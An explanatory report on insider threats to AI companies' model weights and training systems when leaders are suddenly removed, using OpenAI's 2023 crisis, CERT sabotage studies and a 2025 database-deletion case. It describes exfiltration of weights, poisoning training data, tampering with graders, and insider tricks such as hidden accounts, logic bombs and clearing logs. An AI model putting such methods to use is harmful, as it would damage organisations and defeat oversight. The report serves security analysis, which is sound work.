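# Insider access to AI model weights and computing systems when leaders are suddenly removed

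## What can insiders at an AI company reach, and why does a sudden removal matter?

An AI company's most valuable assets are files and computers, and some of its people must be able to reach them every working day. Security specialists use the term "insiders" for current or former employees, contractors and partners who have, or once had, authorised access. Most of the time this arrangement works because the insiders' goals roughly match the company's goals. It can fail within an hour if the board dismisses the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, if the company removes a whole team, or if two groups each claim the right to run the business. People on both sides of a leadership dispute may still hold working credentials (passwords, keys, badges or anything else a system accepts as proof of identity or permission), and it may be unclear who has the right to cancel them.

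### What there is to reach

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, many billions of them in a large model, and they hold most of what a developer pays for in training. RAND (2024), an American research institute, explained why a thief would want them by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. By the estimates it cites, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief still needs enough computers to run the model, and also its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though RAND thought it might be possible to infer that from the weights. The developer's monitoring and account bans don't apply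 to the stolen copy, because they work only on the developer's servers.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and machines fail during that time, so the software saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from late in training can be nearly as valuable as the finished model, and some checkpoints lack the public version's safeguards. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that, during training, Anthropic kept "helpful only" snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, without safeguards, alongside the standard version. They also report that staff had an early version of the model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. An insider may therefore be able to reach a model that outsiders do not know exists.

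The training cluster is the set of linked computers on which all this happens, and the software that schedules and stores the work. A person who administers it can stop a run or delete its checkpoints. Source code consists of the programs that prepare the data and then train, test and serve the model. Research knowledge is what the staff have learned about which methods work and which failed. Some of it is in documents and chat messages, and some is only in memory. RAND judged a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, because it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and because many more people need to know it. Conversations among colleagues can also be useful to a thief. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work in early 2023 and took details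 of how the company designs its technology, though apparently no training data or algorithms.

### Who needs access, and who has authority

AI companies publish little about who holds which permissions, so the table below is an inference from the work each group does. Any real company will differ from it in places.

| Group | What the work requires | What the permissions may also allow |
|---|---|---|
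| Researchers | Starting training runs, testing checkpoints, changing research code | Copying checkpoints, if storage gives full read access |
| Infrastructure engineers | Running the cluster, its storage and its scheduler | Reading, altering or deleting almost anything on it |
| Security staff | Managing accounts and reading activity logs | Granting themselves access, or cancelling other people's |
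| Executives | Reports, budgets and plans, seldom the systems themselves | Little directly, a great deal through people who follow orders |
| Cloud partners | Maintaining the machines that the company rents | Suspending the company's service, or handling the hardware |

Permission to use a model is separate from permission to copy it. RAND observed that most uses of the weights do not need unrestricted read access to the whole file. A researcher can send questions to a model, and a product team can build on it, through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. If a company has built its systems this way, far fewer people could take the weights than work with them.

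AI models now hold permissions too. Delaney and colleagues describe internal models with access to training infrastructure, weights, security controls and code, and they expect models that automate research to need more access. Such a model would typically work through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account can keep working after the employee who created it has lost all their own logins.

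The table's row for executives shows the difference between formal authority, which is the right to decide what happens to a system, and technical access, which is the ability to make it happen. A chief executive may have authority over every machine in the company but a working login on very few of them. An infrastructure engineer three levels down may have privileged access across the whole cluster, with permission to change systems, accounts or security settings, despite having no authority over important decisions.

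When a board removes a leader, cancelling the leader's accounts may cut off email and documents but barely reduce what the leader can get done, because an engineer who still regards the leader as the boss can carry out instructions given over a private phone. The board, meanwhile, may have complete legal authority over the company but no member who knows how to disable an account, so it has to ask someone who does, and that person has to decide whether to obey.

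An employee's physical access can also exceed their authority. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a criminal complaint against an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found it on about 30 September 2026, two days after the company believes it was installed. The engineer had no authority to attend meetings in that room, but cameras had recorded him near it on several earlier dates. The charge is unproved. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court has ordered him to remain in custody. If the allegation is true, an ordinary job in the building gave him enough access to bug confidential executive conversations, without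 permission on any computer system that held them.

### Four kinds of harm

An insider who turns against the company, or against whichever side now controls it, could copy the weights, sabotage systems or training, lock out the rightful managers, or take knowledge to a rival. These actions differ most in how fully anyone can undo them.

Exfiltration is copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission, and for weights it is close to irreversible. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, which slows a thief down, but once a copy is outside, cancelling the thief's credentials has no effect on it. According to Delaney and colleagues, the new holder could train away the model's safety measures, use it to automate their own AI research, or misuse it on a large scale without any of the developer's safeguards.

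An insider who deletes checkpoints or halts a training run does damage that the company notices quickly and can repair if it keeps backups out of that person's reach. Slow corruption is worse because it could compound from one model to the next, and the company might not find it for a long time. Delaney and colleagues describe a rogue insider poisoning the next model's training data, or tampering with the tests and automated graders that shape its behaviour.

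A lockout may leave the data intact but prevent the people entitled to run the company from operating its systems. An administrator changes the passwords, removes the other administrators, and perhaps takes over the master account with the cloud provider. In most businesses this would be plain wrongdoing. It is harder to classify during a leadership dispute, because a rightful manager removing a dismissed executive and a usurper removing a rightful manager would both disable the other's account. The log entry is the same in both cases, so the classification depends on who had authority, which is what the parties dispute.

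Taking knowledge to a rival is the harm that has led to the most court cases, though the recent ones concern files rather than what people remember. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied material about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. A jury convicted him in 2026 of stealing trade secrets, and in August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Neither case involved model weights or grew out of a fight for control of the company.

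Research on AI security has covered these harms unevenly. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded the integrity and availability of models. Delaney and colleagues cover exfiltration, sabotage and the misuse of a model in place, for instance by an employee who uses it to plan a cyberattack. Their three main outcomes do not include lockout, the harm most particular to a struggle for control. The wider field focuses mainly on foreign governments. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Personnel vetting is among the paper's concerns but not its ten most important ones. Foreign and insider threats can overlap, since a foreign service may recruit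 an aggrieved employee, but defences against outside hackers do little to stop an employee with a valid login.

### What abruptness changes

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders under means, motive and opportunity, and these categories help explain why it matters how someone leaves. When an employee gives notice, opportunity usually shrinks before motive has much time to grow, because colleagues take over the employee's accounts and running jobs, and administrators withdraw permissions on an agreed date. A sudden dismissal reverses this order, because the person hears the news, and may be furious, while all their credentials still work.

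The exposure window is the time between a person's removal and the moment their last credential stops working. During that window, the person has much more motive to do harm and still has the same means and opportunity. Background checks at hiring are of limited help because they assess a person before the grievance exists. Someone with a clean ten-year record may have had no reason to do harm until they were removed.

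A sudden removal also leaves no time for a handover, which can cause harm even if nobody intends it. The dismissed person may be the only one who remembers that a service account exists or who holds the key to a set of backups. If administrators cancel all access in that person's name, they may stop a training run that depends on it. If they delay to avoid this, the dismissed person keeps access for longer.

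Confusion about who is in charge can slow the removal of access further. Suppose that a security engineer receives a message ordering the immediate removal of the chief executive's access. An impostor would send the same kind of message. Even if it is genuine, the engineer may doubt that the sender had the right to give the order, and the chief executive may soon order the opposite. Delay gives anyone who means to copy or destroy something more time to do it, but quickly obeying the wrong side locks out the rightful managers.

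Removing a leader, unlike removing an ordinary employee, may also cause many people to leave at once. The company must then find and cancel each person's accounts, and the infrastructure and security staff who would have done this may be among those leaving. Others stay but quietly sympathise with those who left, and nobody has clear grounds to withdraw their access.

The argument that abrupt removals are dangerous therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how access works, with little direct evidence from AI companies. That reasoning doesn't establish how often people act on the opportunity, and most people who lose a job presumably don't take or damage anything.

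### The public record on stolen weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had written in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, "and arguably" a second time. The two statements are compatible because they cover different kinds of incidents.

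RAND's cases are Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model turned up online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In the Mistral case, and apparently the LLaMA case, the copy came from someone the developer had knowingly given the weights to. Nobody is known to have broken into either company. Bengio and colleagues treat theft and leakage as separate ways that weights can get out, and both of these cases were leaks.

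The distinction matters less for the study of insiders, because a partner or customer with authorised access is an insider in the sense used here, and neither company could get the files back once they were public. The leaks are the closest we have to direct evidence that trusted people sometimes release weights. But they are weak evidence about a leading company's closely held models, since Meta had chosen to share LLaMA with outside researchers, and no dismissal or dispute seems to have prompted either leak.

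The absence of a confirmed theft is also limited reassurance, because a theft enters the public record only if the company detects it and someone discloses it. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion into its internal forum but, according to ITPro, did not tell the public, and the press reported it a year later. A company whose weights had been stolen would have stronger reasons to stay silent.

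No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights has come to light in 2026, up to early December. The closest event took place at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two break-ins. Fireworks discovered one on 6 October. The other began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and from there the attackers reached Fireworks' development computers the next day. For a limited set of accounts, the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to the company's statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese summary of the company's notice by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, refers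 more specifically to unfinished model weights.

This was a minor compromise of weights. The models belonged to customers and were incomplete, and it is unclear whether the intruders copied them or only gained access. They were outside criminals whose main aim, by 杨's account, was to steal access to AI models and resell it. The case is relevant to insiders because the early October attackers used Fireworks' own internal credentials. The company's response included cancelling and replacing the affected credentials and service accounts and removing excess permissions. A system that checks only whether a credential is valid will admit a thief who holds one, and will keep admitting a dismissed administrator until their credentials are cancelled.

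## What happened to control of OpenAI's models when its board fired Sam Altman?

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-documented case of a leading AI company removing its chief executive without warning. Several of the people involved later described it under oath, because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft over the company's turn towards profit. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in the spring of 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. As far as the press reported, the witnesses spoke at length about who supported whom that weekend but said almost nothing about who could log in to which systems, which neither side needed to prove.

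### From the firing to the return

OpenAI's business answered to the board of a non-profit. In mid-November 2023 the board's six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people who worked elsewhere, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the three outside members and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

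Altman learned of his firing at noon the next day, a Friday. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, expecting a meeting with Sutskever, and found the three outside directors there too. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* gives Brockman's timeline, in which Sutskever texted him at 12:19 and sent a link to a call at 12:23. On that call, Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job because he was "vital to the company". OpenAI announced the firing at around the same time. Murati had known since the night before, but the rest of the management team found out only afterwards. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had about a minute's notice.

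The board presumably kept its decision secret to stop Altman from organising against it. As a result, the people who ran OpenAI's systems had no time to prepare, unless Murati or Sutskever quietly arranged something on the Thursday night.

Brockman resigned the same day, according to *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). So did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who led the team preparing for dangers from future models, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI scandal*.

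Over the weekend Murati worked to bring Altman back, although her own complaints about him had helped persuade the board to dismiss him. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. She also told staff that she had invited him and Brockman to the office, according to a report by The Information relayed in India TV's *Sam Altman posts his last picture at OpenAI*. Altman went in on Sunday 19 November and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's pass, captioned "first and last time i ever wear one of these" (Goldman, *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI … with a guest badge*).

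Field describes a text in which Altman asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she had "rehired" him, and she replied that he did. The Bloomberg journalist Ashlee Vance, in a post that ForkLog reproduces, described the rehiring as a plan rather than a completed act, meant to force the board either to accept Altman or to fire everyone. The directors did neither, kept Altman out of their meeting, and announced that they stood by their decision to fire him. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

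The same night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he looked forward to working with Shear and announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group (Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, reported that by Monday most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for that group unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. An early count found 505 signatures at a company of about 770 people. The total later passed 700, according to Fortune (2024), or 750, according to Field. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman that he was fired, also signed.

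Murati and Sutskever both later testified that they thought the company might not survive. In recorded testimony, Murati said that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever said he signed because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026), though he still stood by having written a memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local paper that covered the trial, he testified that "It was a Hail Mary" and gave no new reason for his vote to reinstate Altman beyond the instability that the firing had caused.

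On the night of 21 November, California time, the directors relented and let Altman return as chief executive. Of the four who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

### Accounts, laptops and weights

No public record shows whether OpenAI disabled Altman's or Brockman's accounts during those five days. It is also unknown whether anyone collected or remotely locked their laptops, changed the keys to the company's source code, or tightened the controls on its model weights. No one has published who at OpenAI or Microsoft held the highest permissions on the training systems. The evidence reporters have described from that weekend is mostly messages between executives. If an administrator did disable an account, the record would be in a system log, which the lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* had little reason to request.

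No source reports theft or sabotage during the crisis, which is consistent with a memo to staff from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. He wrote that the firing was not a response to wrongdoing or to any problem with safety or confidentiality, and ForkLog quotes him as calling it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. A company that sees a dismissal this way may not treat the dismissed person as a security risk, so OpenAI may not have cut off Altman's access.

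The table sets what the sources document against what one can reasonably infer about access.

| Person or company | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Entered the office on a guest badge two days after the firing | His staff badge may have stopped working; his accounts may or may not have |
| Brockman | The board meant him to stay as president; he quit that day | His logins probably still worked when he decided to leave |
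| Murati | Interim chief executive until Sunday, in constant touch with Altman | She could have ordered staff to cut or restore his access |
| Sutskever | The only one of the four directors behind the firing who worked at OpenAI | He was the board's one member with everyday technical access, until he changed sides |
| Shear | Took over on Sunday night from outside the company | He depended on staff to carry out any order about systems |
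| Microsoft | Supplied the computers and had staff inside OpenAI | It could probably reach the weights or suspend the machines that held them |

The guest badge is the only known sign of changed access, and it is weak evidence. Someone may have deactivated Altman's staff badge on the Friday. He may equally have left it at home when he flew to Las Vegas, or the front desk may have followed its ordinary procedure for a person who no longer worked there. Even a deactivated badge would not show that he had lost his logins, because companies commonly manage those separately from door access.

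Brockman's case is more instructive than Altman's because the directors had planned for only one departure. At least two people left, and the second was Brockman, a programmer who had helped to build the company. Cancelling every one of Altman's accounts at 12:01 would still have left Brockman's open. The board was asking him to stay at that moment, and his exposure window opened when he chose to resign.

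On the Sunday after the firing, the interim chief executive apparently considered Altman an employee again, but the board did not. For some hours, an administrator could have received contradictory orders about his account, though nobody has reported any. In a company without rules for disputes over who is in charge, whoever was on shift would have had to choose which order to follow.

### What Microsoft held

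Microsoft was an unusual investor because it supplied most of what OpenAI needed to operate. It had put in $13 billion and built supercomputers to OpenAI's requirements. GeekWire, which listened to Nadella's testimony in May 2026, reports that he said Microsoft could not afford two such machines, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it took computing power away from its own AI teams. He called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and said he had wanted access to the intellectual property in return.

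According to the Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's technology and sell products based on it, though OpenAI kept the right to sell its own. Microsoft also got OpenAI's "know-how" and a say in "major decisions" that affected the business side of the technology, and it could place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI. But the early agreements gave Microsoft no stake in anything OpenAI made after it reached artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. A restructuring in 2025 removed this large exception.

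On the day of the firing, Nadella reassured customers that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything" it needed for its products (Fortune, 2023). A few days later, he said on the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft would have the people, computing, data and rights to keep developing the technology by itself, as well as to serve the existing product. He added that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Admirers in Silicon Valley passed that remark around in March 2024 (Business Insider's *Silicon Valley is going wild over Satya Nadella's 'baller' comments* (2024)), and Musk's lawyers read it back to him at trial two and a half years after the interview.

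Nadella explained in the interview that Microsoft built the infrastructure and tools and did the "kernel optimizations", tuning the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on the chips. People who do that work on another company's model are very close to its weights, so it seems likely that Microsoft had copies of the weights of OpenAI's released models on machines it administered. It is unclear from the trial coverage how many Microsoft staff could read them or whether this access extended to unreleased models.

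In court, Nadella gave the remark a narrower meaning, saying he had been talking about the technology and customers' confidence that it would outlast the drama. "We have agency," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company.

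As a description of the contracts, this may well be right. Microsoft had no seat on the board in November 2023, could not dismiss or appoint OpenAI's chief executive, and learned of the firing too late to object. But the testimony came from the head of a company that Musk was suing, and conceding "control" would have hurt the company's defence. The distinction also leaves out how much Microsoft could do without control. It could offer jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and the offer was credible because Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the technology for them to use.

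Messages show Nadella's influence on the outcome. On the Sunday, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept, and that it was time to prepare "plan b". Once Altman was on his way back, he and Microsoft executives texted about who should sit on the new board. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former Google Cloud chief (GeekWire saw the unredacted thread). Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it. Greene did not join the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024.

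By the time of the trial, however, Microsoft and OpenAI had made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to offer its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would therefore have somewhat less leverage if the same crisis happened today.

### Why legal power was not enough

The board removed the chief executive and appointed two successors in a weekend, and none of the sources describes a court or a shareholder overruling it. But it needed employees to carry out its decisions, and by Monday perhaps only a few dozen had not threatened to leave. The directors still had authority over the company, which legally owned the model weights, but the staff knew how to train and run the models, and Microsoft owned the computers and had rights to the technology.

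If the staff had left, several hundred researchers could have resumed much the same work at Microsoft without stealing anything, under a licence that OpenAI had granted. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". If she understood them correctly, they were about to defeat their own purpose, because a walkout would have put Altman in charge of a well-supplied laboratory over which they had no authority. But hiring everyone would have caused problems for Microsoft, since moving a company's worth of people takes months and products would have suffered. Nadella testified that he was also trying to keep Altman and Brockman from going to Google or starting a rival.

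The board may well have lost because it handled the firing badly, and a more competent board with the same powers might have won. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he could not get clear reasons out of the directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, also says the board failed to persuade executives and employees. Toner puts much of the blame on Murati, who she thinks could have made the decision legitimate by telling her team that her own concerns lay behind it. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati says she wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification.

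The objection explains why this particular board failed, but it also supports the main point. If the outcome depended on whether one executive would vouch for the decision, the directors' votes could not settle it. The directors needed the consent of people they had not consulted and, in Microsoft's case, had no authority over.

Access to systems played no visible part in the board's defeat. The staff threatened to leave, and there is no sign that anyone threatened to copy the weights, lock the directors out or damage a training run. Revoking access faster would therefore not have saved the board. It might have kept Altman and Brockman away from the models, but revoking access for everyone who signed the letter would have stopped the company's work at once, which the signers were already threatening to do by leaving.

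## How often do removed insiders do harm, and what do they do?

Nobody reported theft or sabotage during OpenAI's crisis, but one episode can't show whether that is usual. There is no reliable estimate of the share of removed employees who go on to harm their employer, in AI or any other industry. Researchers have instead collected cases of harm and looked for what they had in common. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside AI, and the most detailed collection is more than twenty years old.

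### Forty-nine acts of sabotage

In 2002 the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began a joint study of insiders. Their report, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in industries the US government calls critical infrastructure, which range from banking to food, though 63% of the organisations attacked were in information and telecommunications. The study included only incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organisation or hurt a particular person, and excluded those in which the insider acted mainly for money or to steal information.

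The researchers found the incidents in news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's own files on computer fraud. They traced each one back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They read investigators' reports and court records, interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies, and spoke to one of the insiders. For each incident they tried to answer several hundred questions. If the files lacked the answer to a question, they left that incident out of the percentage for that question, so some of the figures below cover fewer than 49 incidents.

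| Matter | What Keeney and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Employment | 59% former employees or contractors, 41% current; 86% had technical jobs |
| Trigger | A specific event or series of events in 92% of cases, most often the end of the job (47%), a dispute with an employer (20%) or a demotion or transfer (13%) |
| Motive | Revenge, at least in part, in 84% |
| Warning signs | 80% had already drawn attention for worrying or inappropriate behaviour; in 31% of cases someone else knew of the plans or activities |
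| Preparation | 62% planned the harm in advance; 27% made technical preparations |
| Method | 61% used only simple means, such as ordinary commands; 56% worked entirely from outside the workplace |
| Discovery | People outside the security staff, including customers, noticed 71% of the incidents |
| Damage | 81% of organisations lost money, from $500 to "tens of millions of dollars" |

Dismissed people are a minority of the study's cases, though it is often useful for thinking about dismissals. Of the former employees, 48% had been fired, 7% had been laid off and 38% had resigned. Employers had therefore removed about 16 of the 49 attackers before they attacked. The study lists the end of a job as a trigger in a higher share of cases, 47%, which presumably includes some people who resigned or who acted before their last day.

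Employers had given 90% of the attackers administrator rights or other privileged access when they hired them. When they attacked, only 43% still had permission to use the system. Another 26% had lost permission but could still get in because nobody had disabled their access. The remaining 31% attacked even though the employer had disabled their access.

Many of them got back in through an account that wasn't theirs. A third of the attackers used another person's username and password, and a fifth used an account they had secretly created. Others knew the password to an account that several administrators shared. Keeney and colleagues could check whether shared passwords were changed in only 26 cases, and in 65% of those the employer had not changed them when the person left. One company fired a system administrator and disabled his account immediately, but forgot to close his remote connection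 through the firewall or change the master password. He logged in after business hours and left the system unusable for three days. Two other organisations each deliberately let a departing worker keep limited access, and both workers used it to attack.

Some insiders planned elaborately. An administrator at a defence manufacturer, angry that his role had shrunk, moved the company's production software onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. He also planted a logic bomb, which is code that runs at a set time or when a set condition is met. After the company fired him for abusing his co-workers, the logic bomb deleted the last copy of the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

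Such preparation takes time, so an employer has a reason to dismiss people without warning, before they have a reason to hide a backdoor. But an employee who has been arguing with managers for months may well expect to be fired, and the defence administrator's grievance began with a reduced role, long before his dismissal. A demotion that leaves a person's access intact may be more dangerous than a dismissal.

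### Why the warning signs look so strong

CERT later studied the 30 best-documented cases from the same material for patterns over time (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008, *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*). All 30 insiders had an unmet expectation about work, such as a promotion, a bonus or freedom to use the company's computers as they liked. Supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of cases. In 87%, the insider had taken technical steps that the organisation failed to detect, such as setting up a hidden account or neglecting to make backups, and in 75% the insider had created a way in that managers didn't know about.

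These percentages are close to 100 partly because the categories are broad. The worrying behaviour included lateness, mood swings, breaches of the dress code and poor hygiene. The disappointments included poor relations with co-workers and requirements that seemed unfair. Most large offices would have several people who fit these categories. Moore and colleagues also write that personal predispositions explain why some insiders turn malicious while co-workers in the same conditions do not. They did not study the co-workers, so their cases can't support that claim. They do warn that nobody can generalise from such case comparisons to a larger population "with any degree of confidence".

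Results also depend on how researchers choose cases. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013) selected cases in which insiders had used programming techniques from the more than 700 in CERT's database. It found 49, coincidentally the same number as in the earlier study. Of these insiders, 34 were current staff and only 13 had left, roughly the reverse of the earlier pattern. The later selection included fraud, and fraudsters usually need to keep their jobs. Where the time of the attack was known, more than half had struck during working hours, whereas 58% of the earlier attacks took place at night, at weekends or on holidays. Most often the insiders used access that the organisation had given them.

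The 2005 and 2013 figures reflect how the cases were selected, so neither set shows whether departing staff are the main danger, although the 2005 figures appear to support that claim and the 2013 figures to contradict it.

### Taking files on the way out

The 2005 study can't show whether removed insiders commit sabotage more often than theft, because it left out people whose main aim was theft. Of the saboteurs it included, 27% read, copied or stole data.

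Collins and colleagues found a few insiders who felt they personally owned their work and took it when they left. They also describe a programmer who had just joined a small networking company when a competitor bought it. He passed the designs and source code of the new owner's product to two outsiders he had recruited to build a rival product. The feeling of ownership is likely to be common, and often understandable, in a company full of researchers who invented the methods they work with.

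In separate work on the theft of intellectual property, CERT's researchers found that many insiders took material within about a month of leaving. CERT has therefore advised employers to review a person's activity for 30 days before and after a resignation. The clustering may partly reflect how companies investigate. An employer who suspects a former employee will look hardest at the last few weeks of logs, and may have deleted anything older. A theft from a year earlier would then go unnoticed and be missing from the database.

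People who resign choose the date, so they can copy what they want before they tell anyone. Someone removed without warning doesn't have that chance unless they expected it. A sudden removal should therefore lower the risk of planned theft, even as it raises the risk of an angry act in the hours that follow. No study has compared these two effects.

Insiders who are given notice can also do harm. Collins and colleagues describe a software developer who moved to another state and became a contractor with worse benefits. When the relationship deteriorated, the company gave him a month's notice and left his remote access on. He logged in during working hours, deleted several programs that were still in development, changed the master password and altered the logs. He then reported that he was having trouble logging in, and resigned at the end of the day.

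### The missing denominator

The CERT studies do not establish how often removed insiders do harm. They count some of the insiders who did harm but not the total number removed, because employees who left without damaging anything do not appear in court records.

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers find 10 former administrators who sabotaged their employers, 8 of whom had behaved worryingly beforehand. Suppose also that 10% of the administrators who did no harm had behaved the same way. The researchers don't know how many administrators were removed in total, and the number could be 200 or 20,000.

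| | 200 removed | 20,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Known saboteurs | 10 | 10 |
| Share of removed people who sabotaged | 5% | 0.05% |
| Saboteurs who had behaved worryingly | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless people who had behaved worryingly | 19 | 1,999 |
| Chance that a person who behaved worryingly was a saboteur | 30% | 0.4% |

The finding that 80% of saboteurs showed warning signs would be the same whether there had been 200 removals or 20,000. With 200, a manager who saw those signs would have good reason to worry, but with 20,000, a manager who suspected sabotage whenever they appeared would be wrong about 250 times for each time they were right.

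The known cases also undercount the harm. Keeney and colleagues give reasons why organisations don't report insiders: the damage is too small to prosecute, the evidence is weak, or the publicity would hurt the organisation. Every incident in their sample led to a report to law enforcement or a civil lawsuit, and 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges. The sample therefore omits incidents that employers settled privately or never noticed. Secret copying is easier to miss than a deleted database, so the known cases probably undercount theft more than sabotage.

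The same gap limits what we can learn from the study about defences. The 31% who attacked after losing their access show that disabling someone's own account is sometimes not enough. But 31% is not the failure rate for disabling accounts, because anyone stopped that way would not be in the sample.

Surveys avoid part of the problem because they include organisations with nothing to report. Keeney and colleagues cite a 2004 survey of 500 security and law-enforcement executives, run by their own two institutions and the magazine *CSO*. Among respondents who could tell where an attack had come from, 29% reported known or suspected attacks by insiders in the previous year. Because this is a share of respondents, and the question covered current staff as well as people who had left, the figure doesn't measure the risk from one removed person. Many of the newer surveys come from companies that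 sell monitoring software. Court records are a better source for 2025 and 2026 because they establish in detail what a few people did, though they also don't show how many insiders were removed in total.

The rate is probably still low. US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, and very few of those people commit sabotage, even with a generous allowance for hidden cases. Most of them never had privileged access, so the rate among administrators could be many times higher and still be small. A company that removes a leader needs to plan for sabotage because it could do serious damage, even though any one person is unlikely to commit it.

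### The Akhter brothers

The clearest recent example of harm after a dismissal took place at Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. Opexus fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter on 18 February 2025. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), which calls Opexus "Company-1", gives the prosecutors' account of that afternoon almost minute by minute.

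- **About 4:50 p.m.** The company fired the brothers. It disabled Sohaib's Windows account and had cut his connection to the network, but Muneeb's access still worked.
- **4:55 p.m.** Sohaib tried to log in and failed. Muneeb got in and told his brother that he was still connected.
- **4:56 p.m.** Muneeb opened a government agency's database, blocked other users from connecting or making changes, and gave the command to delete it.
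- **4:58 p.m.** He deleted a live database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security.
- **4:59 p.m.** He asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases.
- **5:52 p.m.** By now he had deleted about 96 databases, many of them holding freedom-of-information records and sensitive investigative files.
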